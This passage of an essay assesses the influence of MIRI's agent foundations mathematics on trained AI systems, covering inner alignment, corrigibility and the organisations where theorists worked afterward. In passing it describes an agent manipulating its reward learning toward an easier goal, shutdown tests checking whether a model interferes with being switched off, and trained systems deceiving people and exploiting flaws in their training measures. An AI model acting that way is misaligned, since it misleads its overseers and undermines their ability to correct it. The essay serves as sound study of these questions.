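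The employee's reply explains how MIRI could keep its conclusion when the technology changed. But if the case for alarm is the same however a machine works inside, it does not rest on results about provability or about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Those results would also be most useful to designers building a machine they understood, which is not the kind that companies went on to build.

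### Which ideas reached trained systems?

MIRI has claimed a good deal of influence. Its 2018 list of conceptual progress begins with the general understanding that AI accidents are an important risk, and goes on to corrigibility, logical induction and reflective oracles. It includes no trained system that anyone designed or repaired using these results. During the 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked about MIRI's greatest successes. An employee named the agent foundations team and said that many of its ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency" in AI. He was giving his own opinion, and it was about how people talk and think.

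The clearest example of influence is the idea of inner alignment. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI mentioned a forthcoming paper, "The Inner Alignment Problem", alongside its theoretical work. The paper was by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant, who had led the work on logical induction. It came out as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and by the end of 2019 MIRI was recommending it as an introduction to the whole subject. It deals with the danger that a trained system will pursue a goal of its own, which evolution illustrates.

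Researchers then used the idea to assess practical proposals. In 2020 Hubinger, who was at MIRI, compared eleven plans for building safe advanced AI mostly with techniques like those already in use. According to MIRI, he assessed each plan on cost, performance, outer alignment (whether developers are training for the right goal) and inner alignment (whether the trained system adopts that goal). The distinction between outer and inner alignment is a contribution to thinking about neural networks, and it came partly from people who had worked on ideal agents. But people can apply it without knowing any of the theorems in the earlier papers.

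A more direct mathematical successor to the off switch is "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online", which Armstrong published in 2020 with three researchers at DeepMind, Jan Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg. The paper shows how an agent that is still learning what its goal should be could manipulate the learning process to end up with an easier goal, and gives conditions under which it cannot. Armstrong had been working on related problems since his exploding AI of 2010, so this line of theory did reach people at a leading AI company, though the publication doesn't show that the company used the theory in a product.

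The vocabulary of this research has spread further than its mathematics, which makes the influence of the mathematics easy to overestimate. For example, a tester might tell a language model that it is about to be switched off and watch whether it interferes. *Corrigibility* described this behaviour in 2015, and the tester may use the paper's title as the name for what the test measures. But the paper's formula balances two explicit scores, one for normal operation and one for shutting down. A language model has no such pair of scores to inspect, and the test would work equally well if nobody had written the formula. Showing that the mathematics mattered would require an example of a test or training method that people designed differently because of it.

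Meanwhile, companies adopted something closer to Dewey's alternative. They train language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on people's judgements of the models' answers, which requires no theory of ideal agents. But Dewey wanted people to approve the steps of a system's reasoning, whereas developers often reward a model only for a good final answer, or for solving a problem whose answer a computer can check. His reason for thinking a disastrous decision would be unlikely does not cover a system trained that way.

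Events have not directly tested Dewey's 25%, because it was an estimate of what a finished theory would do and nobody finished one. Most of his estimate depended on advanced AI turning out to be unlike the systems of 2017. The strongest systems since then have still been neural networks trained by gradient descent, which counts against the theory. MIRI's employee thought other events had supported the institute, because trained systems had begun to deceive people and to exploit flaws in the measures used to train them, as MIRI had long warned. He admitted that these warnings did not come from a detailed account of how the systems work. MIRI can therefore claim some success in anticipating problems, but it has not shown that its mathematics helps to solve them.

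### Theory after MIRI

After MIRI closed the team, theorists had trouble finding anywhere else to work. A new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied for money on behalf of several former staff but received relatively little, and most of them looked for funding individually. Some supporters still welcomed the separation, because they thought that donors who disliked MIRI's political campaign might still fund mathematics and that the researchers would be better off outside an organisation that had lost hope in their work.

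A new team has since formed at an organisation called Resolution. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* says that its members want to continue the tradition that produced logical induction, reflective oracles, tiling agents and corrigibility. It counts *Risks from Learned Optimization* as part of that tradition. The members wrote that joining was not a "moral or technical endorsement" of everything else Resolution does. Other theorists kept working too. In 2025 Demski and two colleagues published their sketches on trust between agents, and Wyeth and Hutter published their results on AIXI.

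Some people now argue for theory on the grounds that AI may soon do much of the research. When MIRI announced that it was closing the team, one commenter drafted an open letter of protest, arguing that this kind of research should be ready for a time when AI systems could help with it. Another asked why an institute that wanted to pause AI development would not support the research that a pause was meant to allow. MIRI's representative answered that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this kind.

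AI would help most if writing proofs were the slow part of the work, as it was for the engineers who verified seL4, but at MIRI it often was not. The proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* took less than a week, and Soares valued the idea behind the paper more than the proof. In 2018 MIRI wrote that naming a problem precisely is "half the battle", and that nobody yet knew how to do this for alignment. An AI that only proved theorems on request would save researchers that time, but they would still have to decide which theorems to ask for. An AI that could also suggest good definitions would change the field much more, and people would then have to judge whether its definitions captured what they cared about.
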